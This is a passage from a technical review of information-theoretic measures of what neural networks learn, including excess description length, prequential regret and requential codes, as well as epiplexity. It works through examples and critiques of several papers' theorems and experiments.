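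They also prove that the difference between EDL and SDL per example shrinks to zero as the data grow, if the final network approaches the best achievable loss. They describe this as EDL converging to SDL, but the difference in total bits can still grow without limit. Suppose the excess loss after i examples is proportional to 1/√i. Over n examples, SDL then grows as 2√n and EDL as √n, so EDL stays at half of SDL.

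A further claim is that EDL gives an upper limit on how much training improves the loss on new data. Their formula for the improvement is

L(θ₀) − L(θ*) = [L(θ₀) − L̄] + EDL/n,

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights, L̄ is the average loss during training, and L(θ*) and EDL are expected values. In our example, the loss falls from 1 to 0.469, an improvement of 0.531 bits per label, and EDL accounts for only 0.050 of it. If training helps at all on average, EDL/n is a lower limit on the improvement.

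EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a slower learner needs 1,880 guesses to find the same rule, its EDL is about 1,000 bits instead of 500, even if its final network is identical. The researchers regard this dependence as useful because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. But the less efficient learner gets the higher score, so a larger EDL needn't mean the final network contains more structure.

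### Does EDL vanish on random labels?

Random labels contain nothing that helps predict new ones, so a measure of learned structure should be zero for them. But if the network memorizes 10,000 random binary labels, regret is 10,000 bits. SDL is zero, provided that the network guesses with equal probabilities while Alice sends the labels, because each label then takes 1 bit to send, which is also the best achievable loss.

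The researchers who proposed EDL state that its expected value is zero too. Their argument is that memorized labels don't help with new ones, so the held-out loss stays at chance. That the labels don't help is certain, but they may well do harm. Suppose that after memorizing its training labels, the network gives one of the two labels probability 0.9 on every new input. It is right half the time, and its average loss is

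½ × 0.152 + ½ × 3.322 = 1.74 bits.

If the first pass took 10,000 bits, EDL is about 10,000 − 17,370 = −7,370 bits.

The appendix allows for a held-out loss above chance, but then relies on the theorem that EDL can't be negative. That theorem's condition is very restrictive for random labels, because guessing with equal probabilities is already optimal. A network that starts there can't change its predictions for new inputs without making them worse on average, so it can memorize labels and still meet the condition only if memorizing them doesn't affect its other predictions.

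EDL can also be positive, either because an untrained network starts out overconfident and learns to be less certain, or because the labels are random but unequally common. In the second case, the label frequencies are a real regularity that the network can learn. For example, if 90% of the labels are "yes", the network can still learn to predict "yes" after we shuffle them. We can therefore expect a clear zero only if the network starts at chance, we choose the final network before it overfits, and the labels are balanced or the network at least already predicts their frequencies before training.

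### How many bits can one label teach?

A binary label that takes 1 bit under the uniform code can eliminate far more than half of the possible rules. Suppose the learner takes a vote among m rules, as in the 30-bit example in the previous section. If one label eliminates all but one rule, the learner's uncertainty about which rule is correct falls by log2 m bits. The paper that proposed EDL calls this hypothesis collapse and suggests that it explains how a single example can improve a language model so much. The model may already have several ways to respond and need only an example to indicate which one to use.

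The formal statement assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the m rules are spread evenly over the K possible labels, with m/K rules predicting each one. It concludes that the example adds log2 K bits to EDL and improves generalization by log2 m bits. But together the two conditions imply that m/K = 1, so there must be as many rules as labels, and the two amounts must be equal. With binary labels, there are two rules and both amounts are 1 bit. The appendix mentions that the amounts coincide when m = K, but not that its conditions require this.

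Without the second condition, the proposition's limit on the contribution of one example, the smaller of log2 K and log2 m, can fail. Suppose there are 1,024 rules for binary labels, and for a certain input, 1,023 of them predict 0 and one predicts 1. If the label is 1, the vote gave it probability 1/1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits. Only one rule is left, so the held-out loss is zero and EDL is 10 bits, above the limit of 1 bit.

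The limit does hold on average. If each of the 1,024 rules is equally likely to be true, the label is almost always 0, and its expected cost is only

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 = 0.011 bits.

On average, a learner with accurate expectations uses at most log2 K bits to encode each label and gains at most that many bits of information about the rule. The paper at one point allows the mutual information between a label and the rule to exceed the label's entropy, which is impossible because mutual information is an average. One surprising label can teach the learner a great deal, but such labels are rare when its expectations are accurate.

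### Rare rules, separate facts and answer formats

Other small models show what raises or lowers EDL. If a rule saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs, learning it improves the average held-out loss by only 0.01 bits. The researchers conclude that structure in rare inputs contributes little, which is true of the improvement in loss but not of total EDL. Suppose a learner has to guess 20 relevant labels before it finds the rule. With 10,000 examples, about 100 fall under the rule, and learning it contributes 20 bits to EDL, the same as for a rule that covers every input.

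The training and held-out data also have to come from the same distribution. For example, all 100 training examples might come from the rare 1% of inputs, while the held-out data come from all inputs. If the other inputs still take 1 bit each, EDL is 20 − 100 × 0.99 = −79 bits, even though the network has learned the rare rule perfectly.

The next model is a task made up of K separate facts. Each example concerns one fact, chosen at random, and the learner knows a fact once it has seen it. If an unknown fact takes Δ bits more than a known one, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

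K Δ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 facts and Δ = 1, this gives an EDL of 5 bits after 100 examples, 534 after 1,790 and almost 1,000 after 10,000. EDL per example rises at first because the held-out loss stays high until the learner has seen enough facts. It peaks at 0.30 bits after about 1,790 examples. The paper describes EDL as accelerating until n approaches K ln K, about 6,900 examples here, when the learner has seen nearly every fact. Under the paper's formula, however, EDL grows fastest at n = K, or 1,000 examples, when the learner has seen 63% of the facts.

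A lookup table is one such learner. If the held-out data contain the same inputs as the training data, the previous section's table for 64 recurring inputs has an EDL of 63 bits, as does a rule that took 64 labels to learn. EDL includes stored answers whose inputs recur in the held-out data and leaves out the rest.

The last model separates the format of an answer from its content. A language model may have to learn to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", which takes few examples but can save many bits. Suppose the format adds 5 bits per answer at first and the language model learns it steadily over 20 examples, while the content adds 1 bit and takes 10,000 examples to learn. EDL per example is then about 2.5 bits after 20 examples, falls to 0.10 after 1,000, and rises to 0.51 after 10,000. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 examples would show only the fall. The researchers advise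 avoiding this by counting only the bits for the answer itself or by teaching the format beforehand.

### Does fine-tuning bring out an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller data set. If the model gets better at a task, it may have acquired a new ability (teaching) or learned to use one it already had (elicitation). The difference matters for safety tests, since someone could use very little data to bring out a dangerous ability a model already has.

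*Bits That Count* uses EDL to tell these cases apart in experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. A few bits from a single example were often enough to recover much of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

The EDL paper summarizes companion experiments on fine-tuning models with 1 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families among others, on data sets of different sizes. When the model already had the relevant ability, EDL per token fell steadily as the data set grew. When it had to learn the ability, EDL per token first rose, much as in the model with separate facts. With randomly permuted labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

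A falling curve is weak evidence of an existing ability, though. If a model starts without the ability and its excess loss falls in proportion to 1/√i, its EDL per example also falls from the start. EDL per example rises at first only if learning begins slowly, and the answer-format example shows that an early fall may come from something unrelated to the ability.

The researchers therefore also varied the models' prior knowledge, by teaching them a skill such as multiplication, written with the usual operator, before fine-tuning them on a related task. The amount of information needed for that task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the rising curve became a falling one. This is much better evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. But a low EDL doesn't necessarily imply prior knowledge, because a new rule can also be easy to learn. A model that had never seen a 30-bit rule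 might still learn it from a few dozen labels.

Other studies limit the number of weights that training may change, which more directly limits how much information training can add to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by training 13 numbers of 16 bits each. Even if every bit mattered, those 208 bits could hardly encode the ability to solve such problems, so most of that ability must have come from the original model.

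EDL may also help predict when a small adapter will be enough. LoRA, a common type of adapter, trains a limited set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the companion experiments, adapters started to do worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicitation, and about 1 bit or more for teaching. The researchers attribute this to the task requiring more information than the adapter can hold.

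For elicitation, that explanation doesn't fit well with measurements of how much adapters can store. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports a capacity of a couple of bits per trainable weight, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 3.95 bits for full fine-tuning. An adapter that falls behind at 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per weight uses at most a twentieth of a two-bit capacity for what EDL counts. It may have filled the rest with details of the training examples, which EDL leaves out, or it may be unable to make the required change for reasons unrelated to storage. The researchers leave the theoretical basis of these thresholds open.

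## Does prequential regret bound a network's complexity and predict how well it generalizes?

Regret includes the labels a network has stored, so it might indicate how complex the network is and how much worse it does on new data than on its training data. Yang and colleagues argue for both. They give a proof that regret bounds the description length of the weights, derive a guarantee about test errors, and measure how closely regret correlates with the gap between training and test performance in 639 networks. The theorem about the weights holds in a slightly weaker form and the measured correlation is strong, but the guarantee about test errors appears to be vacuous.

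### The description length of the weights

The weight codes described earlier need a prior that Alice and Bob choose. Yang and colleagues instead use a distribution that the training procedure produces. If we kept the n training inputs fixed and endlessly repeated the process of drawing their labels from the true source and training the network, some weight settings would come up more often than others. The ideal code for the weights uses −log2 T(θ | X) bits for the setting θ, where T(θ | X) is the frequency of that setting and X stands for all the inputs. Nobody could construct this code for a real network, but its average length is well defined.

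With Y standing for all the labels, the theorem is

expected regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y).

H(θ | X) is the average number of bits that this code uses for the weights. H(θ | X, Y) is the randomness that remains in the weights once the labels are known, for example from shuffling the data. Bob can recover those bits, as in bits-back coding, so Alice subtracts them. If a shared seed fixes every random choice, H(θ | X, Y) is zero.

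The proof assumes that

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

The left side is the probability that the final network gives to its training labels. The right side looks at all the imaginary runs that ended with the weights θ and asks what share of them had these labels. By Bayes' rule,

T(Y | X, θ) = P(Y | X) × T(θ | X, Y) / T(θ | X),

where P is the true source of the labels. Let Q_preq be the probability that the prequential code gives to the whole sequence of labels. Regret is log2 [Q_θ(Y | X) / Q_preq(Y | X)], so the assumption and Bayes' rule together give

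regret ≥ log2 [T(θ | X, Y) / T(θ | X)] + log2 [P(Y | X) / Q_preq(Y | X)].

The average of the first term is the description length of the weights. The average of the second is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so we can drop it and the theorem follows.

Yang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when a network fits its training labels closely and many label sequences lead to the same weights. They say it fails if the network underfits, because the left side is then small. It also fails under strong memorization, because the weights identify the labels almost uniquely and the right side approaches 1.

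The assumption is stricter than this suggests. For given inputs and weights, both sides are probability distributions over the same label sequences. Each adds up to 1, so one can be at least as large as the other for every sequence that leads to those weights only if the two are equal. The network's predictions would have to match exactly what can be inferred from its weights about the training labels, which is unlikely in real networks.

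To see how much this matters, we can keep the term that the assumption removes. It is the number of extra bits the final network uses to encode its training labels, compared with the best code that someone could build from its weights. Then, without any assumption,

expected regret = weights + first-pass excess − final excess,

where the first-pass excess is the KL divergence that the proof drops. For the 10,000 noisy labels of the previous section, a tenth of them flipped, this gives:

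| Final network | Weights (bits) | First-pass excess (bits) | Final excess (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the rule | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Stores every label, with probability 1 | 4,690 | 500 | 0 | 5,190 |
| Stores every label, with probability 0.99 | 4,690 | 500 | 145 | 5,045 |
| Found the rule, then went back to guessing | 0 | 500 | 5,310 | −4,810 |

The network that stores labels with probability 0.99 violates the assumption, but its regret is still larger than the description length of its weights. The theorem's conclusion only requires the final excess to be no larger than the first-pass excess. The final excess can't be larger than the final network's code length for the training labels, so expected regret is always at least the description length of the weights minus that code length. If the network has almost no training loss, this bound is nearly the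 same as the original theorem's.

A bigger limitation is that this description length leaves out the rule. The true source follows the same rule in every imaginary run, so weights that contain only the rule take zero bits. The 4,690 bits in the table specify which labels were flipped. If every photograph settled its own label beyond doubt, and a seed fixed the training, every run would end with the same weights, and they would take zero bits however complicated the network was. The theorem therefore limits how much label noise the weights have stored. The bits used to learn the rule are in the term that the proof drops. (They would count towards the weights if we treated the rule itself as a random draw.)

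### A guarantee that allows every test example to be wrong

Yang and colleagues next combine their theorem with a result of Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, which relates test errors to the number of bits needed to send labels to someone who has the inputs. Banerjee and Langford, in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, explain the result with coloured balls. A bucket contains n red balls for the training examples and t blue balls for the test examples. If a classifier makes a errors in training and b in testing, we can think of its errors as a + b balls drawn from the bucket. Bucket(a, b) is the probability that at least b of them are blue. If describing the classifier takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of test errors is no larger than the largest b for which

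Bucket(a, b) ≥ δ × 2^(−k).

Suppose Alice picks a rule from the list of 2^30, which takes 30 bits to describe, and it makes no errors on 1,000 training examples. With 1,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 2^(−34.3). The probability that 34 errors all fall in the test half is 2^(−34.4), just below the threshold. So, with at least 95% confidence, the rule makes at most 33 test errors, an error rate of 3.3%.

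The description language must not depend on how the examples are split into training and test sets. The list of rules meets this requirement, but T(θ | X) doesn't, because it depends on which inputs the network trained on. Yang and colleagues solve this by including the split in the description. There are C(n + t, n) possible splits, and in their Theorem 5.3 the threshold becomes

(δ/2) × 2^(−2R/δ) / C(n + t, n),

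where R is the expected regret. (They write m for the number of training examples and n for the number of test examples.)

Now suppose that every test example is wrong, so b = t. All the blue balls must then be among those drawn, and

Bucket(a, t) = C(n, a) / C(n + t, a + t) = C(t + a, a) / C(n + t, n).

This probability has the same denominator as the threshold. The theorem assumes that the expected regret isn't negative, so the threshold's numerator is below 1. The probability's numerator is at least 1, so the probability is always above the threshold. As stated in the paper's first version, of 15 October 2026, Theorem 5.3 appears to allow the network to get every test example wrong, whatever the regret and however well the network fits its training data.

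This is because even a total failure on the test set provides only limited evidence. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, only one of the C(n + t, n) possible splits separates the examples this way. Naming that split takes log₂ C(n + t, n) bits, which is also the most evidence the failure can provide. For 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples, that is 1,994 bits. If Alice also had to name the split, her 30-bit rule would guarantee nothing.

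Theorem 5.5, which covers training with random choices, has the same problem. It bounds a divergence between the error rate on the training set and the error rate on the training and test sets combined. With 15,000 training and 10,000 test examples, this divergence can't exceed 0.74 bits even if the network gets every test example wrong, but the bound's term for the split alone is 1.62 bits.

Removing the term for the split probably wouldn't make the guarantee useful for networks like these, because the formula also multiplies regret by 2/δ, which is 40 when δ = 0.05. For the same numbers of examples, the bound would rule out total failure only if the regret were below about 607 bits, or 0.04 bits per label. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly has a regret about as large as its prequential code length, and Blier and Ollivier's prequential code for CIFAR-10 used 0.9 bits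 per label with more than three times as much data.

This problem doesn't affect the theorem about the weights, which doesn't involve a test set, or the experiments, which measure test performance directly.

### Regret and the generalization gap in 639 networks

The generalization gap is test loss minus training loss or, measured in accuracy, training accuracy minus test accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on 15,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three network depths, three weight decay strengths, three batch sizes, five data subsets and four random seeds. They encoded the labels in up to 40 blocks, with warm starts. Regret per label had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with both versions of the gap.

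They compared this with results in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), for which Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues trained 540 networks with the same combinations of settings. The information bottleneck is the idea that a good internal representation keeps what the input reveals about the label and discards the rest. Kawaguchi and colleagues also measure how much information about the training set is held in the layers that produce the representation, because a network could have a compact representation and still overfit. Yang and colleagues prove that a description length of the weights is an upper limit on this amount.

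| Measure | Correlation with the loss gap | Correlation with the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Representation and weights, averaged over seeds | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Representation and weights | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Representation only | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Final training loss | −0.84 | −0.87 |

Yang and colleagues' comparison omits the measure averaged over seeds and the final training loss, although Kawaguchi and colleagues report both. Regret correlates more strongly with the loss gap than either, but the training loss requires no theory or extra computation. In these networks, a lower training loss mostly went with a larger gap. Regret's advantage is larger in linear correlation than in rank correlation. Its rank correlation with the loss gap is 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the measure averaged over seeds.

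The compared figures also come from different networks. Only the regret figures come from Yang and colleagues' own networks, which they trained block by block. They excluded networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less, whereas Kawaguchi and colleagues' performance statistics for all 540 networks include accuracies as low as 54%. Those 540 networks are also far from independent, because they formed clusters that depended mostly on batch size and weight decay. Differences between a few groups may therefore account for much of the correlation. Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

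Yang and colleagues also trained 99 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, varying the depth, weight decay or dropout one at a time, and again found correlations above 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. These three had training accuracy below 25% because strong weight decay kept them from fitting the data. As in the last row of the earlier table, each final network encoded the training labels in more bits than the whole prequential message used. The researchers couldn't compare regret with the information-bottleneck measures, because estimating those measures took longer than their 48-hour limit.

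### Why regret follows the gap

The correlation is less surprising if we divide the relation between regret and EDL from the previous section by n:

regret / n = (L_test − L_train) + EDL / n.

Regret per label will therefore follow the gap closely when EDL per label varies little between networks or rises and falls with the gap.

Regret per label is the average loss on labels the network hasn't trained on yet minus the final training loss, so it is roughly a generalization gap with the test loss measured on earlier versions of the network. This makes it useful when there are no examples to spare for a test set, although training on the 40 blocks takes about six times as much computation as one ordinary training run. But the correlation doesn't show that the description length of the weights explains why networks generalize, because the same correlation could arise even if the weight theorem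 were false.

Testing earlier versions of a network can also give a guarantee about performance on new data without describing the weights. Blum, Kalai and Langford showed in 1999, according to *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, that progressive validation, which tests each example before training on it, gives about as tight a bound as a separate test set of the same size. The guarantee applies to a classifier chosen at random from those produced during training, which on average has trained on half the examples. It doesn't cover the final network, which may have overfitted since.

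Regret has the same limitation, because once the training loss is zero, more training can't change the regret, but the test loss can keep rising. For example, the two networks in the previous section that stored every label had the same regret, but generalization gaps of 0.47 and 0.60 bits per label. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* derives a more extreme case, in which regret grows more slowly than the number of examples. Regret per label then goes to zero whatever the size of the gap. EDL per label approaches the training loss minus the test loss, so any remaining gap appears only as a negative EDL.

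### Two readings of the area under the loss curve

On a plot of the loss on each new example, regret is the area between the curve and the final training loss. Finzi and colleagues use a similar area, above the final loss, as a simple estimate of epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. They interpret a larger area as a sign that there was more to learn, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments a larger area was associated with worse generalization.

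Part of the difference comes from which loss is used as the area's lower boundary. If a network sees each example only once, its final loss is a loss on new examples, and the area is close to EDL. Yang and colleagues' networks go through the full training set up to 200 times, so their training loss can fall far below their test loss. In Kawaguchi and colleagues' 540 networks, the average training loss was 0.31 bits per label and the average test loss was 1.40. For 15,000 labels, this gap amounts to about 16 kbits. Unlike EDL, regret includes this gap, much of which may come from memorized labels.

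The two groups also make different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compare networks trained on the same task, so every network has the same structure to find. A network can have a larger regret because it learned more slowly or stored more of its training labels, and both are undesirable. Epiplexity is meant for comparing data. If the same learner trains on two data sets and stores nothing, it will probably have a larger area on the one with more to learn. Finzi and colleagues find that rearranging data can increase both the structure and the performance on other kinds of data, although the training loss gets worse. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

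The two readings are easy to confuse in the noisy-label example. A network that learns the 500-bit rule and then stores every label has a regret of 5,190 bits, almost the same as the 5,000 bits for a network that learns a 5,000-bit rule and stores nothing. A held-out test would distinguish the two networks, because EDL is 5,000 bits for the one that learned the longer rule but only 500 for the one that stored its labels, provided the stored labels don't affect its other predictions.

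## Can a model be coded without also coding its training data?

A prequential message contains both the training data and the model, so subtracting the code length of the data seems to leave the code length of the model. But Bob can't decode a difference between two lengths, and the difference may also be a bad estimate. The subtraction relies on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity,

K(model) = K(data and model) − K(data, given the model),

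which holds up to small terms. Finzi and colleagues point out that we have only upper limits for the two quantities on the right. The prequential code length is an upper limit for the first, and the final network's code length for the data is an upper limit for the second. If the second limit is too high, we subtract too much.

In the example with 10,000 noisy labels, subtracting 4,690 bits from the prequential code's 5,190 leaves 500 bits for the network that has learned the rule. If a better decoder could use the same weights to recover the labels from only 4,000 bits, the weights might take up to 1,190 bits to describe. The 500-bit estimate can also be too high, because slow learning makes the prequential code longer than necessary.

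### Sending only the choice of samples

Qiu and colleagues' requential code is a message for the model alone. It works for generative models, which can produce samples as well as give them probabilities, as a language model does with text. Alice trains one network, the teacher, on real data and keeps it to herself. She and Bob each hold a copy of a second network, the student, with the same starting weights. They then repeat five steps:

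1. The student and a shared random seed define a numbered list of samples, which is the same for Alice and Bob.
2. Alice picks one sample from the list, using a rule that makes her picks follow the teacher's distribution.
3. She sends Bob its number.
4. Bob generates the sample with that number.
5. Both train their copy of the student on the sample, so the copies stay identical.

At the end Bob has the trained student, although Alice never sent him the teacher or any real data.

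Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 0.5, the teacher gives it 0.9, and each sample is a series of 1,000 coin tosses. The student is equally likely to produce any of the 2^1000 possible series. A series from the teacher typically has about 900 heads, and there are roughly 2^469 such series. So only about one in 2^531 of the student's samples looks as if it came from the teacher. Alice has to go about 2^531 places down the list to find one, so the message giving its number is about 531 bits long.

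More generally, if the teacher assigns probability Q(x) to a sample x and the student assigns it P(x), the number takes about log2(Q(x)/P(x)) bits. The average over the teacher's samples is KL(Q‖P), which is 0.531 bits per toss here.

If Alice had to send one particular series from the teacher using the student's probabilities, she would need 1,000 bits. The additional 469 bits only specify which of the many typical series it is. Bob doesn't need to know that, because any of them would train the student about equally well. The saving remains as the student improves:

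| Student's probability of heads | Sending particular tosses (bits per toss) | Sending a choice of sample (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 |

In the last row the student matches the teacher, so Alice can always take the first sample on the list. A prequential code would still use 0.469 bits per toss, however long training continued.

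The table leaves out some overhead. Bob doesn't know the KL divergence in advance, so Alice needs a code for the numbers that works whatever their size. Qiu and colleagues prove that a message then takes at most

KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits

on average. For 1,000 tosses this is 554 bits, but a message about a single toss could take 7, so Alice should choose large samples. In the experiments, one sample is a whole training batch of 100,000 tokens or more.

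No computer can search through 2^531 samples. Havasi and colleagues avoided such a search by splitting a network's weights into blocks. Splitting the tosses into blocks of 20 would reduce the search to about 1,600 samples per block, but the overhead would raise the limit on the total to about 1,145 bits, which is more than it takes to send the tosses directly.

Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the message's length without writing it. They draw the training samples directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same kind of training, and add up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also show that the actual message would rarely be much longer than the sum. For a language model with 100 million weights, they estimate that the random variation is below 1% with 99% probability. Nobody could produce the message in practice,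 but the mathematical results below require only that the code exists.

### Choosing a teacher slightly ahead of the student

The teacher can change during training, and small differences between teacher and student take disproportionately few bits. Suppose the student's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps, with one toss per step. If the teacher gives heads 0.9 from the start, the four KL divergences add up to 1.08 bits. If the teacher is always just one step ahead, at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, they add up to only 0.15 bits. (This assumes that the student moves equally fast in both cases.)

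Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student and train it on real data, so the divergence between the two starts at zero. They then shorten the code in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it predicts as well as before. The student isn't trained during this time, so the retraining adds nothing to the code. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was.

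A different teacher might shorten the code further, so the requential code length is an upper bound on the student's description length. How close it comes to the minimum depends partly on the researchers' skill.

### Results for text and images

The first comparison used Transformers with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or small images. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. Its total length was under 4 bits per weight, while the prequential code used more than 32, making it longer than the uncompressed weights. The subtraction estimate was also well above the requential code length, so in these experiments it was too large, at least as a measure of the bits needed to describe a network that predicts about equally well.

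Larger networks had shorter descriptions at the same level of performance. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 1.7 to 247 million weights on images and on text split into characters, and networks with 14 million to 1 billion weights on ordinary web text. They measured how many bits each network needed to reach the smallest network's final loss. This number fell as the networks grew, because a larger network learns more from each sample and so needs fewer samples. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions showed the same pattern. Larger networks also give Bob more computation to decode the message, and the researchers suspect that a similar amount of computation could shorten the codes for small networks.

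The trend is encouraging for attempts to guarantee performance on new data. One theorem says that, with high probability, a language model's expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C nats per token,

where V is the number of different tokens and Σ depends on how much the loss varies. C is approximately L ln 2 / D, where L is the model's code length in bits and D the number of training tokens. (The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model.)

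A common recipe for using a fixed amount of computation well is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. The requential code then takes roughly 1 bit per weight. If V is 50,257, the two terms without Σ come to 0.92 bits per token, compared with 2.92 at 4 bits per weight. For networks trained with this recipe, Qiu and colleagues' guarantee was better than that of an idealized 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy. Their guarantee also improved as the networks grew, because the code length rose more slowly than the number of weights. On text split into characters, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.38 bits per character for the network with 247 million weights.

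The expected loss in the theorem holds the training text fixed and averages over what each next token could have been. The theorem doesn't directly cover predictions that follow entirely new text, so it is somewhat weaker than the guarantee about test data that the researchers describe.

In another experiment, a network trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but C rose faster, and the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data. The researchers interpret this as gradual memorization. Part of the increase may come from the code itself, because each step can add bits but none can remove them, so the code length still includes anything the student learned and later forgot.

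The last comparison used 5 billion tokens of each of four kinds of data. Random strings and simple repeating strings gave very short requential codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. The prequential code was about equally long for random strings, images and text, because most of its bits described unpredictable details.

### What Bob receives

To use the code on an existing model (the teacher), researchers first have to train another model (the student) to imitate it, which is called distillation. Bob receives the student, which has different weights from the teacher and only approximates its predictions. Qiu and colleagues describe the student as a lossy compression of the teacher.

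This limits what we can learn about memorization from the code. The student never trains on the real data, so if the teacher has memorized a passage, the student can learn it only from the samples the teacher accepts. A passage that rarely appears in those samples will probably be lost, so the student may have a short description even if the original weights store a great deal of text. The description length also doesn't separate the stored text that does reach the student from the rules it has learned.

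### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

A code for the model alone is also useful for asking how much structure there is in a data set. Sophistication is one answer, but it assumes an observer with unlimited time, and nobody can compute it. Finzi and colleagues limit the observer's time instead. They consider all programs P that can generate samples and calculate their probabilities within T steps, and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code on average:

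P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is a whole data set drawn at random from some source, and E is the average over such data sets. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. The two parts of the code are then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|,

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)].

For a million fair coin tosses, a very short program can give every sequence the probability 2^(−1,000,000), which makes the total code length a million bits plus a small constant c. No program can bring the data part below a million bits on average, because that is the entropy of the tosses. So in the code with the smallest total, the model part can't be longer than c bits, and fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity.

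Pseudorandom data are more interesting. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed, of 256 bits for example, into a long sequence that no fast test can reliably tell from coin tosses. If the sequence has a million bits, its Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits, since there are only 2^256 possible seeds. An observer with unlimited time could try them all. For an observer who has to finish in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time), Finzi and colleagues prove that the sequence has

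H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where n is the length of the sequence and ε is a negligibly small number that measures how well fast tests can detect the generator. Almost everything counts as noise and almost nothing as structure.

The proof shows that a program that predicts the generator's sequences well could be used to detect the generator. Suppose a fast program often gave these sequences a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)), which would save t bits. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) sequences can have such a high probability, and a sequence of real coin tosses is one of them with probability at most 2^(−t). If the program gave such a high probability much more often to the generator's sequences than to coin tosses, running it and checking the probability would be a fast test that detects the generator, and we assumed that no such test exists. The data part must therefore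 be almost n bits long. The total needn't be more than n + c bits, which leaves very few bits for the model.

The result depends on the seed being random. If the data set is one fixed sequence, its seed can be written into the program, which then prints the million bits quickly and exactly. The model part is then a few hundred bits long and the data part is empty. No practical learner could find this program, but the definition limits only a program's running time, not the time needed to find it. Epiplexity is therefore a property of a data source and an observer, and applying it to a single file requires an assumption about where the file came from.

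There is also little proof that high epiplexity exists. Finzi and colleagues show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They note that this lower bound is far below the amount of structure that natural data seem to contain, for which the evidence is experimental.

### Three simple rules with different results

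One experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule can be written as eight 0s and 1s, and there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained Transformers to predict the final row from the first.

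| Rule | What the network's loss did | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. Rule 30 produces rows that the network can't distinguish from noise. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, some of which the network can gradually learn to predict. Although each rule can be specified in only 8 bits, the networks extracted very different amounts of structure from the rules' output.

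I don't think the experiment measures epiplexity as defined. A short program could apply the rule 48 times, which takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less work than a Transformer does to make one prediction. By the definition, all three data sets should therefore have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy. The high values come from what a Transformer can learn when it has to predict the final row directly.

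A further experiment with rule 54 supports this. Some networks were allowed to write out the intermediate rows before predicting the last one. With little computation, they did worse than networks that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better, and the total description length and the estimated epiplexity both dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule step by step.

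Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition could be restricted to programs that a given training method can reach with a given kind of network. The results for the three rules then make sense, but they reflect the network as much as the data.

### Estimating epiplexity with two codes

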